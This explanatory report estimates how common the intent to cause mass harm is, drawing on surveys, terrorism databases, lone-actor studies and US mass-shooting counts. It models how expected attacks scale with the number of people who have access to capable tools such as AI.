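# How common is the intent to cause mass harm, and how does risk grow as more people get access to dangerous tools?

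## What exactly is being estimated?

Mass-harm intent is a serious aim to kill or injure many people, shown by effort and not only by words. Researchers who study terrorism, mass shootings and the misuse of technology try to estimate its base rate, which is how often it occurs in a defined population over a defined time, before anything is known about the individuals. Every serious estimate of the rate is tiny, but the number of people with the intent also depends on the size of the population. If one person in a million has some dangerous trait, a town of 50,000 will most likely have nobody with it, while a product with a billion users will have about a thousand users with it.

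Artificial intelligence has made this arithmetic a practical matter, because one tool can reach a very large number of people and give some of them skills that used to be scarce. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites warnings from several AI companies that their models would soon be able to help novices make known biological threats. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes cybercriminals who can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge and skill. This help is usually called uplift, which means how much a tool increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. A capable tool does harm only if somebody wants to do harm with it, so any estimate of the risk needs a number for how many such people there are, and that number depends heavily on what one counts.

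### From violent thought to completed attack

Violent thoughts are common. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, cite research in which as many as 91% of college students reported homicidal thoughts. Far fewer people report seriously considering a shooting. Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen of the University of Michigan asked 7,034 US adults whether they had "seriously thought about shooting another person". According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers 1 June 2026* (2026), 3.3% had done so in the past twelve months and 7.3% at some point in their lives. Of those who had ever had such thoughts, 8% had taken a gun to a specific place where they might carry out a shooting, according to the University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people, but study suggests options*. That is roughly 0.6% of adults. Half of the people with such thoughts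 had an enemy in mind, and only a quarter named someone they did not know, so most of these thoughts do not show an intent to cause mass harm.

Endorsing violence differs from thinking about it, and survey estimates of endorsement vary widely with the wording of the question. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, surveyed 8,248 US adults. Only 2.5% said political violence was usually or always justified in general, but 35.6% said so for at least one of 20 specific aims, such as stopping police violence or stopping illegal immigration. The questionnaire defined violence as force strong enough to cause pain or injury, which would include a hard shove. In the same survey, 1.8% said they were very or completely willing to kill a person to advance an important political objective.

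That last figure is 18,000 per million adults. Righetti cites figures of 50 to 80 per million people a year for all US homicides, whatever the motive, so almost nobody who gives the answer acts on it. The 1.8% were 117 respondents, few enough for careless or joking answers to matter, so some presumably never meant it. People's predictions of their own behaviour give a similar figure. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, fewer than 2% of 8,620 respondents thought it very or extremely likely that they would shoot someone in a situation where they considered political violence justified.

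McCauley and Moskalenko explain the gap with two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who justify violence for it, to the few who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who target civilians. A person's place in one pyramid is a poor guide to their place in the other. Their main example comes from polls of Muslims in the United States and Britain, in which at least 5% saw suicide bombing in defence of Islam as sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist violence. They estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act.

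People also skip levels. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) report that people can become terrorists without any earlier activism, and some join in violence for love, status or escape and adopt the ideology later, if at all. Estimating attacks by multiplying the number of believers by the share who go further misses these people. Righetti makes such an estimate and treats the result as a lower bound, partly because ideology is only one source of intent.

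Effort is a better thing to count. Righetti separates people who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would take real steps of their own accord, and counts only those who put in at least a month of serious, sustained work. This is a threshold for catastrophic intent, the much rarer aim to kill thousands or more without regard to who they are. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Righetti's rough estimate, 32% of those who last one month would last three, 16% would last six and 8% would last a year. So if a tool cut the work needed for an attack from a year to three months, four times as many of the people who start would last long enough to finish, even if the number who want to attack stayed the same. If a tool made mass killing effortless, the relevant group would be everyone willing to press the button,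 and nobody has a good count of them.

Counts of intent, attempts and completed attacks also differ. Public records show about eight US incidents with the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with the intent was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. Most attempts fail or fall short. Only about one in ten recorded terrorist attacks in the United States killed anyone, and one in four in Europe.

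### Person-years and the choice of denominator

Comparing such figures requires a common unit, the person-year, so that lifetime figures aren't mistaken for yearly ones. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so a million people over one year and 100,000 people over ten years both supply a million person-years. If 1% of people with radical ideas act at some point in forty years, the yearly rate is about 250 per million person-years. Righetti directly estimates the yearly rate of violent action among believers at between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000, or roughly 2 to 170 per million person-years. Most of the gap between "one in a hundred" and "one in 6,000" comes from measuring the first over forty years and the second over one.

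Choosing whose years to count is harder. The table uses two of Righetti's reference classes (sets of past events similar enough to the one in question to give a starting estimate) and adds a row that averages the pilots' cases over all adults worldwide.

| Events | Number | Denominator | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | about 250 million US adults | 0.08 |
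| Public mass shootings only | 158 | about 250 million US adults | 0.015 |
| Murder-suicide attempts by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | about 333,000 pilots | 0.3 |
| The same six attempts | 6 | very roughly 4 billion adults | 0.00003 |

The two pilot rates describe the same six events and are both correct, but they differ by a factor of about ten thousand. The higher one is the rate among pilots, which is relevant to an airline because only pilots control airliners. The lower one is the risk that a random adult will do this, which has little practical use. Six is also a small count, so the same underlying rate could plausibly have produced three cases or ten.

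Digital products raise the same problem. Suppose that ten users in a billion make a serious attempt at mass harm in a year, and that all ten belong to the 1% of users with some relevant training. The rate is 0.01 per million user-years across the whole product but 1 per million among the trained users, a hundredfold difference for the same behaviour. Counting users also differs from counting people, because one person can hold several accounts and many accounts are active for only part of a year. A rate can be applied only to the kind of population it was calculated for. Applying the pilots' figure of 0.3 to all adults would produce a ten-thousandfold error that isn't visible in the calculation itself.

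### The basic formula

With a rate and a matching population, the expected number of attacks follows by multiplication:

expected events per year = people with access × yearly rate of serious attempts × chance of being capable × chance of not being stopped

or, in symbols, λ = N × r × c × s.

- N is the number of people who can use the capability in question during the year. The number and the kind of people together make up its access breadth.
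- r is the number of serious attempts per person-year among those people. "Serious" needs a threshold, such as a month of effort, and the same threshold has to hold for the factors that follow.
- c is the chance that someone who makes a serious attempt has, or can get, the skill, money and persistence to carry it through. Uplift acts mainly here.
- s is the chance that nobody stops a capable attempt, whether police, a supplier, a relative or the safeguards of the tool itself.

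In an invented example, a billion people have access and r is 0.01 per million person-years, which makes ten serious attempts a year. If one attempt in a hundred is capable and half of the capable ones escape detection, λ is 0.05, or one attack every twenty years on average. If c rises from 1% to 10% and intent stays the same, the average becomes one attack every two years.

Righetti uses a formula of this kind for lone actors, people who plan and carry out an attack without direction from a group. The formula also includes the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers by attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They count attempts separately because a criminal hacker can attack many targets in a year, while few people who attempt a massacre are able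 to attempt another. In their models, AI raised the total through all four factors, and no single factor dominated.

The factors also depend on one another, so treating them as independent leads to wrong estimates. People skilled enough to complete the hard technical part of a plot are probably also better than average at avoiding mistakes elsewhere, so s has to be the chance for capable attackers, not for attackers in general. Ability also affects willingness. Righetti argues that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and 20%. In the scenario where AI gives strong help, Righetti therefore doubles the rate of attempts among people without a specialist doctorate. A tool that seems to change only c may thus change r as well. Because c and r both vary between groups of users, the sum is best done group by group.

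### From an expected number to a probability

λ is an average, and averages below one are hard to picture. Converting it to a probability takes one step. If each of N people independently has a small chance p of carrying out an attack this year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, which is very close to exp(−Np), or exp(−λ). The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − exp(−λ).

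For λ = 0.01, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1%. Righetti's central estimate for a lone actor's attack with an engineered virus, without further help from AI, is also 1% a year, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. For λ = 1, the chance is about 63%. With an average of one attack a year, more than a third of years would have none and about a quarter would have two or more. For λ = 3, the chance is about 95%.

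When λ, the expected number of attacks, is small, doubling the number of people with access roughly doubles the chance of an attack. But doubling λ from 3 to 6 raises that chance only from 95% to 99.8%, even though the expected harm still doubles. The expected number is therefore more informative for common kinds of misuse, while for very rare catastrophes the two figures are nearly equal.

The conversion assumes that attacks are independent and that their rate is constant. Neither assumption fits terrorism very well. According to figures Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and one attack can inspire others. For the same average rate, clustering lowers the chance that a given year has any attack and raises the chance that it has several. If λ is 0 in half of all years and 2 in the other half, the average is still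 1, but the chance of at least one attack in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% to 43%.

### What can be learned from no events at all

For the worst kinds of attack, the count is often zero, which gives an estimated rate of zero however many person-years it is divided by. That estimate is not credible. Medicine has the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule of thumb that they credit to Hanley. If n patients have had no events, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. With person-years in place of patients, the 3 follows from the formula above, because an expected count of 3 gives a 95% chance of at least one event. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be less than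 5%.

No events in 300 million person-years thus puts the rate below 0.01 per million person-years. If a company has a billion users and no attacks in a year, it can put the rate below three per billion. If the true rate were at that limit, the company should expect three attacks the following year, or nine if it tripled its users. However large the population, a year without an attack cannot rule out a rate that would produce an average of three attacks the next year in a population of the same size.

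The rule of three gives an upper bound, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because the pessimism compounds when several such bounds are multiplied, and the product lies well beyond the 95% level of each bound alone. Using a rule-of-three bound for every factor in the basic formula would give a number with no clear meaning.

A record without attacks puts an upper limit on the product r × c × s, but we can learn little about r from it. No deliberate release has ever set off an epidemic. Over fifty years and some 4 billion adults, that puts the rate of successful attacks below about 0.000015 per million person-years. But if only one would-be attacker in a thousand had the ability, the rate of serious attempts could be a thousand times higher and the record would look the same. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk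 part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that many people and groups would have the motive if the means were widely available. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the motive itself exceptionally rare, though several found an attempt once in a generation plausible. The absence of attacks fits both views, and we could tell which is right only after c rises, by seeing whether attacks follow.

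## How often do people carry out terrorist attacks, alone or in groups?

People carry out thousands of terrorist attacks a year, so researchers can calculate a rate, whereas they can only set an upper limit for deliberate epidemics because nobody has yet caused one. Terrorism is the most obvious reference class for the intent to cause mass harm, but it is imperfect because many terrorists do not want to kill anybody.

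The Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue maintained by an American research consortium, lists about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide from 2010 to 2019, or 1.4 per million person-years. The combined rate for the European Union, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand is about one attack a year for every 3 million people, or 0.33 per million person-years. Rates for particular movements, calculated per estimated member or sympathiser, vary much more widely.

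| Group | Attacks a year per million members, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | about 60 |
| Northern Irish unionists | low tens |
| Muslims in the UK and US with radical views, such as support for suicide bombing | low tens |
| All US Muslims | 1.7 |
| All UK Muslims; the UK left; the UK right; vegans in the UK and US | below 1 |
| US Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | below 1 |
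| US Democrats who think political violence is sometimes justified | below 0.1 |
| US opponents of abortion; environmentalists in the UK and US | below 0.1 |

This table is not a reliable ranking of how dangerous the groups are, because some rows cover a whole movement and others only its fringe. A question about suicide bombing probably picks out more extreme people than a question about whether political violence is ever justified, which raises the rate for radical Muslims relative to the rates for Republicans and Democrats. The figure for Northern Irish nationalists would fall if the denominator included nationalists in the rest of Ireland. The environmentalists' figure is probably too high because it includes attacks by animal-rights groups, but a figure for only those environmentalists who approve of violence might be much higher. Several of the group sizes rest on a single survey, sometimes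 from a different year than the attacks. The groups are also ones for which numbers were easy to find, not a random sample.

The table does show that attacks are rare even among people who approve of them. At 60 attacks per million members a year, more than 99.9% of members would take no part in one, even if every attack involved ten people. The rate for radical Muslims, in the low tens per million, falls within Righetti's range of 2 to 170 violent acts per million believers.

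A second database, TerrorismTracker, lists far fewer attacks in the West than the Global Terrorism Database. It is run by the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly and used in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). It contains 1,449 attacks in the West from 2007 to 2025, an average of 76 a year, with a peak of 176 in 2017. The Global Terrorism Database's rate implies about 300 a year among the roughly 900 million people in the Western countries listed above. The two lists of countries may not match exactly, but most of the gap must come from differences in what each database counts as terrorism. Any such rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, even before accounting for missing plots.

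### Attackers who act alone

The worldwide rate of terrorism mostly reflects attacks by organisations at war. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, 98% of deaths from terrorism between 2007 and 2025 occurred in countries involved in a conflict at the time, and four organisations caused 70% of the deaths in 2025. These organisations have members, money and often territory, so we can infer little from their attack rate about how many private individuals would carry out attacks.

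In the West, by contrast, lone actors carried out 93% of the fatal attacks of the past five years. They probably made up a smaller share of plots, because they were three times as likely as groups of two or more to succeed in carrying out an attack. Analysts could link 44% of Western attacks to a specific group in 2007 but fewer than 20% in 2025.

Four collections of cases supply most of what researchers know about lone actors. Two of them describe attackers but are not meant to be complete counts. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined the backgrounds and behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists. The Forensic Panel, a forensic consultancy, points out that the list includes people who only planned an attack. Horgan told the National Institute of Justice that the three main categories were religious, extreme right-wing and single-issue, such as animal protection. The paper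 found no uniform profile and reported that many, but by no means all, of the 119 were socially isolated.

The FBI's *Lone Offender* study reviewed 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015 by people who had radicalised mostly inside the country. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reports that 33 of the attacks were fatal, with 258 people killed and 982 injured. Fifty-two attacks in 44 years is about 1.2 a year, well below the number other researchers found for part of the same period, so the FBI's cases are better treated as a sample than as a full count.

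The remaining two collections aim to be complete, so they can be used to calculate a rate. In *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, Hamm and Spaaij (2015) looked for every US case between 1940 and 2013 in which one person committed political violence outside any terrorist organisation and without direction from others. They found 98. They left 15 of these out of the main analysis because they were sting operations, in which undercover agents or informants took part in the plot, so more than one person was involved. Of the other 83 attackers, 38 were active before 2001 and 45 from 2001 onwards.

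Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016) studied thirty European countries from 2000 to 2014 in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. They started with the Global Terrorism Database, searched the press in local languages, and then asked national experts what was missing. They found 98 plots, by coincidence the same number as in the American study, and 72 of them became attacks. Great Britain had 38 of the plots, and ten countries had none. The definition is looser than the American one in one respect, because it includes cells of two or three people if nobody outside directed them.

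### A rate per million person-years

Dividing these counts by the populations gives the following rates. The population figures are rounded averages over each period and include children.

| Count | Person-years | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 98 lone-actor plots, thirty European countries, 2000–2014 (Ellis and colleagues) | 510 million × 15 = 7.65 billion | 0.013 |
| The 72 that became attacks | 7.65 billion | 0.009 |
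| 45 lone attackers, United States, 2001–2013 (Hamm and Spaaij) | 300 million × 13 = 3.9 billion | 0.012 |
| 38 lone attackers, United States, 1940–2000 (Hamm and Spaaij) | 203 million × 61 = 12.4 billion | 0.003 |
| The 171 attacks by those 38 | 12.4 billion | 0.014 |

Two research teams, with different definitions and on different continents, arrive at about 0.01 lone attackers per million person-years for the early 2000s, or one a year for every 100 million people. Counting only adults would raise the rate by about a quarter to a third.

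The American rows also show why it matters whether one counts attackers or attacks. Estimates of how many people have the intent should count attackers, and estimates of harm should count attacks. Before 2001, about 40% of the lone attackers struck more than once. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", committed 16 bombings over 17 years, and the racist serial killer Joseph Paul Franklin was responsible for an estimated 23 attacks in four years. From 2001, the 45 lone attackers committed 45 attacks. The rate of attacks per capita therefore barely changed between the two periods, while the rate of attackers roughly quadrupled. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because a minor case from 1955 is harder to find than one from 2005.

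More recent European figures are higher. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks for 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. Lone actors carried out 12 of the completed attacks, or 0.027 per million people in a union of about 450 million. In the previous year, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, lone actors were behind 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks, including foiled ones, or 0.044 per million from jihadists alone. These counts are small, and 12 attacks in one year could easily have been 7 or 18 by chance. Ellis and colleagues also used a stricter filter than national police forces do, dropping any case without positive evidence on every point of their definition, such as the number of perpetrators.

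A reasonable range for lone-actor terrorism in rich countries at peace is therefore 0.01 to 0.05 known plots and attacks per million person-years, or 10 to 50 a year among a billion people. The rate varies between groups within those countries. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a general-population sample and found that criminal convictions, military experience, unemployment and diagnosed mental disorders were more common among the terrorists.

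### How many of them wanted as many deaths as possible?

None of these datasets records how many people the attacker hoped to kill. Researchers have to infer it from how many people died, whom the attacker targeted and what the attacker said.

Most recorded terrorist attacks kill nobody. About one in ten in the United States and one in four in Europe caused deaths. The share is much higher in the FBI's sample of lone attackers, where 33 of 52 attacks were fatal. Ellis and colleagues found that 76% of the European lone-actor plots caused no deaths and 58% caused neither deaths nor injuries. The plots killed an average of two people each, or 1.2 without Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on a single day in 2011. Organisations do not usually kill on a large scale either. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025, of which one killed more than 100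 people. Five attacks did so in 2024.

Attacks can kill few people because the attackers are incompetent or because they don't want to kill many. Fewer than half of the European plots involving explosives led to an attack, and those attacks killed fewer than one person on average, though the plotters presumably meant to kill more. Some attackers did not want to kill anyone. Left-wing and anarchist extremists carried out half of the attacks completed in the European Union in 2025, and they mostly chose buildings or vehicles and hurt nobody. Other attackers want to kill particular people. The assassin of Charlie Kirk, an American political influencer, had one target, and after 2001 the main targets of American lone attackers were uniformed police officers and soldiers, according to Hamm and Spaaij.

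Jihadist attackers come closest to indiscriminate killing. Nine of the 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025 were jihadist, and they mostly targeted random people in public places. Europol describes a man who stabbed people outside a bar in Bielefeld, Germany, after deciding to kill as many randomly selected people as possible. If all nine attackers wanted a high death toll, they would account for about two in five completed attacks. Multiplying the lone-actor range by this share gives a rate of 0.004 to 0.02 per million person-years. The true figure could be lower, since an attacker who picks random victims may be satisfied with killing a few, or higher, since right-wing extremists have also committed massacres. Eight of the nine attackers used knives, and we can't tell from a knife attack whether the attacker would have killed thousands if they could.

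There is also a general argument that terrorists should not want thousands or millions of deaths. Organisations such as al-Qaeda or the IRA have political goals, such as the withdrawal of foreign troops or a united Ireland. To achieve them, they need a government that can make concessions and a population to live under the new order, so killing too many people would defeat their purpose. Ideologies that truly favour human extinction are very rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds a practical reason. A failed experiment can expose a network or waste scarce money, so groups prefer cheap, reliable methods that already produce the fear they want. For the same reason, most have taken little interest in mass-casualty biological weapons.

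The argument is sound, and political aims do seem to rule out annihilation, but a group with such aims can kill a great many people before the killing becomes self-defeating. Hamas has political aims, and its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,150 people. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000.

The political argument for restraint applies less to individuals than to organisations. A lone attacker has no supporters to lose and no territory to govern afterwards, and some have no political aim at all. In 2025, 40% of Western attacks had no clear link to a group or an ideology, although the Institute for Economics & Peace attributes part of this to missing information. Europol reports more "nihilistic violent extremism", a loose label for extremists from online communities that glorify violence. Some of them want violence for its own sake, and others hope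 to speed up the collapse of society. Organisations have the strongest reasons for restraint, and they have also had most of the means to kill on a large scale. A technology that gave individuals those means would remove the practical obstacle for the people who have the least political reason to hold back.

### Plots that never reach the databases

Every count so far includes only events that somebody noticed and reported. Ellis and colleagues warn that their dataset leaves out plots that the planner abandoned or the authorities stopped early and kept quiet about. It also leaves out attacks that the press described as hate crimes in too little detail to classify. Hungary, for example, has no cases in the dataset despite known xenophobic violence.

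Published foiling rates give a rough idea of how many known plots there are for each completed attack. If police foil 68% of known plots, the other 32% go ahead, so there are about three known plots for every completed attack.

| Source and period | Share of known plots that failed or that police foiled | Known plots per completed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues, lone actors in Europe, 2000–2014 | 27% | 1.4 |
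| Europol, all attacks in the EU, 2025 | 51% | 2.0 |
| Institute for Economics & Peace, adult-only plots, 2022–2025 | 68% | 3.1 |
| Institute for Economics & Peace, plots involving a minor, 2022–2025 | 97% | 33 |

The proportions vary partly because they cover different sets of attacks. In Europol's figures for 2025, police foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks and none of the 12 left-wing and anarchist ones, so the proportion depends on the mix of ideologies. The figure for minors is so high that many of their plots were probably far from ready. Few of them might meet a threshold such as Righetti's month of serious, sustained work.

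Foiled plots are also an unrepresentative sample of all plots. Ellis and colleagues found that the authorities prevented 18% of attacks planned by people with military training or experience, compared with 36% of those planned by people without it. The numbers are small and the researchers do not claim a causal link, but the pattern fits the earlier point that capable attackers are also better at avoiding detection. If so, plots that go undetected until the day of the attack are on average more dangerous than those detected earlier.

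Counting arrests gives a higher estimate of intent than counting attacks. EU states reported 486 arrests for terrorist offences in 2025. Most were for offences such as propaganda, membership or financing, but 66 were mainly for planning or preparing an attack. That is 0.15 per million person-years, about three times the top of the range for lone actors. The arrest figure includes members of groups, though, several arrests may belong to a single plot, and some of the suspects will turn out to be innocent. In the US, including the 15 sting cases would raise the rate after 2001 from 0.012 to 0.015 per million. The people in those cases showed willingness but perhaps not much initiative, and nobody knows how many would have gone ahead without an undercover agent.

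Most lone attackers disclose something beforehand, so there is often a chance to notice a plot. But plots that someone drops without telling anybody leave no trace, so no dataset can put an upper limit on the number of people who plan an attack for a few weeks and then lose interest. Leaving them out makes little difference to a rate like Righetti's, which counts only sustained effort.

The figures also depend on definitions. EU law sets only minimum rules for what counts as a terrorist offence, and Europol's totals follow each country's own classification. Violence linked to the Com network, a set of online groups that encourage their members to commit extortion, arson or murder, may be terrorism in one country and ordinary crime in another. Definitions of a lone attacker differ as well. A father and son shot 15 people dead at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. If nobody directed them,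 they would be lone actors under the European definition and a group under the American one. This difference has little effect on the rate, since Ellis and colleagues' figure falls only from 0.013 to 0.010 per million when limited to the 79 plots by single individuals. The definition of terrorism itself has a far larger effect, as the gap between the two international databases shows.

### Waves

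Terrorism comes in waves, so a ten-year average may not describe any single year well. In TerrorismTracker, attacks in the West fell from 176 in 2017 to 53 in 2025, or from about 0.2 to 0.06 per million person-years. The Global Terrorism Database's averages for 2010 to 2019 cover the rise and fall of the Islamic State and are probably too high for the West today.

Deaths from terrorism have varied more in single regions than worldwide. The Institute for Economics & Peace describes a series of phases, from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan through the Arab Spring and the rise of the Islamic State to the current insurgencies in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. Worldwide, deaths peaked at 10,882 in 2015 and were down to 5,582 in 2025. Since 2007, they have fallen by 99% in Iraq, while the Sahel's share of the world total has risen from under 1% to more than half. An estimate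 of the risk in Burkina Faso based on its record in 2010 would have been wrong by orders of magnitude.

The number of deaths varies even more from year to year than the number of attacks. The West had 52 attacks in 2024 and 53 in 2025, yet deaths rose from 15 to 57. The attack at Bondi Beach and a truck attack in New Orleans account for half of the 2025 deaths. A trend in deaths over two or three years can therefore result from a few people succeeding, without any change in how many want to carry out such attacks.

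Imitation and wars abroad are both likely causes of the waves. Hamm and Spaaij found signs of copycat attacks in a third of their cases, though they had not set out to look for them. The Institute for Economics & Peace expects the conflict with Iran that began in February 2026 to raise the risk of attacks in Western countries. If it is right, the low Western counts of the early 2020s are a poor guide to the next few years. The most recent rate is probably the best starting point for a one-year forecast, but for a ten-year forecast it makes more sense to allow for another peak like that of 2017, when there were about three times as many Western attacks as in 2025.

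## What do school attacks and public mass shootings show about the wish to kill strangers?

Most people who open fire in a school, a shop or an office have no political aim, so the political reasons for restraint do not apply to them. They may therefore be a better guide to indiscriminate intent than terrorists are. Most of the research on them comes from the United States, where such attacks are unusually common and guns are easy to get.

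### The American rate

The criminologist Grant Duwe, in *Patterns and prevalence of lethal mass violence*, counted 845 US mass shootings from 1976 to 2018, 158 of them public. Duwe defines a mass shooting as one in which someone shoots and kills at least four people. It counts as public if it happens in a public place within 24 hours and is unconnected to another crime, such as a robbery or a gang dispute. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2021), which funds research on violence, puts the average at 3.7 public mass shootings a year.

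The first section's rates for these counts, 0.08 and 0.015 per million person-years, are somewhat too low because they are based on 250 million adults, about the number in 2018. The country had only about 150 million adults in 1976, and the average over the whole period was closer to 205 million. Using that average gives 0.10 mass shootings and 0.018 public mass shootings per million adult person-years.

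The two rates differ fivefold because most mass shootings happen at home or during another crime. *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021) reports that nearly half of all shootings with four or more deaths are by gunmen who kill their own families, and that nearly 20% have a profit motive, such as killing the witnesses to a robbery. A father who shoots his wife and children has no wish to kill strangers, so only the lower rate is relevant here. Even in public mass shootings, 37% of the victims knew their attacker.

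A threshold of four deaths measures an attack's outcome, which may differ from what the attacker wanted. On 15 October 2026, a 16-year-old killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, according to Sandy Hook Promise (2026), a gun violence prevention charity. The Associated Press' early report, *Multiple Victims, Including Children, Believed Dead in Shooting at Oregon Elementary School* (2026), gave a toll of at least five. With four victims dead, the attack just meets Duwe's threshold. If one of them had survived, the attack would not count, although the attacker's intent would have been the same.

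Other definitions produce very different totals. The Gun Violence Archive counts every incident in which gunfire hits at least four people. It recorded 690 in 2021 and 407 in 2025, according to *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026). Fox, using a definition close to Duwe's, counts eight public mass shootings in 2021. Nearly half of the Archive's incidents have no deaths, and only 7% have four or more. Definitions of "public" also vary. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) lists 402 mass public shootings between 1966 and 2020, while two databases that require four deaths list 174 and 177 for the same years.

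The FBI counts "active shooters", people who are killing or trying to kill others in a populated area, according to Police Magazine. This count comes closer to measuring intent because it includes attackers who fail. Nearly half of these incidents end with at most one death. WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a notice from a security network for water utilities, lists 34 incidents in 2025, up from 24 in 2024. Both years were well below the 2020 to 2024 average of 45.

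| What counts as an event | Period | Events | Rate per million adult person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunfire hits four or more people, anywhere | 2025 | 407 | 1.5 |
| Attacker harms three or more people in public, with any weapon | 2016–2020 | 173 | 0.14 |
| Active shooter, whatever the number of victims | 2025 | 34 | 0.13 |
| Gunman kills four or more people, anywhere | 1976–2018 | 845 | 0.10 |
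| Gunman kills four or more people in public, with no link to another crime | 1976–2018 | 158 | 0.018 |

The two rates around 0.13 are the most useful for estimating mass-harm intent because they cover most attackers who tried to kill many people, as well as the few who succeeded. However, they also include some attackers with narrower aims and leave out everyone the police stopped in time.

Counts of school shootings depend even more on the definition. The K-12 School Shooting Database includes every case in which someone fires a gun or brandishes it with intent to harm, or a bullet hits school property, so many entries are disputes or stray shots. Its yearly total peaked at 352 in 2023, according to Facilities Dive. *How many school shootings in 2025?* (Riedman, 2025), by the database's founder, gives 232 for 2025, and his *How many school shootings during spring 2026?* (2026) reports that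 the spring had the fewest incidents in five years. The Violence Project's *K-12 School Homicides* covers only fatal attacks, including shootings. It lists 398 since 2000, with 36 in 2022, 35 in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

School incidents fell in 2025 while the FBI's count of active shooters rose. Such small numbers can move in opposite directions by chance, and they also depend on how cases are classified. The FBI lists four active shooters at schools and colleges in 2025, while Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, counts eight at schools alone. He objects in particular that the FBI left the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis out of that category. A gunman there killed two children and wounded 27 other people during a prayer service. Riedman's total seems to include two people with replica guns, who could not have shot anyone.

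### Other countries

Other countries have such attacks too, including the one at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, but at a much lower rate. Fox and several colleagues compared American shootings from 1976 to 2012 with a list of foreign ones. In the United States, 76% of the shootings killed six people or fewer, compared with 40% of the foreign ones, probably because small attacks abroad often go unreported in the international press. After estimating how many foreign shootings were missing from the list, the researchers put the American share of the world's public mass shootings at about 25%, a preliminary figure. Another researcher had earlier estimated 31%, and an estimate that included political terrorism was below 3%.

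The United States had a little under 5% of the world's population in those years but 25% of the public mass shootings, so its rate per head was about seven times the rate elsewhere. That puts the rest of the world at roughly 0.003 shootings per million adults per year. Among a billion adults, there would be 18 public mass shootings a year at the American rate and about three at the rate elsewhere.

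Part of this gap probably comes from c in the formula from the first section, the chance that someone who makes an attempt is capable of carrying it through, so Americans may not be seven times as likely to want to kill strangers. Guns raise that chance a great deal. Of the 173 public attacks in the table, 126 involved a gun. Of those, 105 killed someone, compared with fewer than half of the attacks with knives, vehicles and other weapons. In a country with few guns, a would-be killer will often kill fewer than four people and so not be counted in the comparison. Within the United States, too, public mass shootings are less likely in states that require a permit to buy a gun.

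### Grievance, despair and the wish to kill

The U.S. Secret Service studies attackers' lives and motives to help others intervene earlier. Its report *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examined all 41 attacks its researchers could find between 2008 and 2017 in which a current or recent pupil deliberately used a weapon at a school and hurt at least one person. They left out gang violence and spontaneous fights. They had police files for 36 of the attacks, often with journals, interviews and phone data.

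The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers the 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020 in which someone harmed at least three people in a public or semi-public place. The attackers killed 513 people and injured 1,234. The study used only open sources, such as news reports and court records.

| | School attacks, 2008–2017 | Public mass attacks, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 83% | 51% |
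| Wish to kill | 37% | 7% |
| Suicidal motive, or no plan to survive | 41% | 19% |
| Fame | 10% | 6% |
| Psychotic symptoms | 12% | 14% |
| Ideology or bias | not listed | 18% |
| Attacker had a specific person in mind | 73% | 32% |
| Attacker chose random victims | 41% | 68% |

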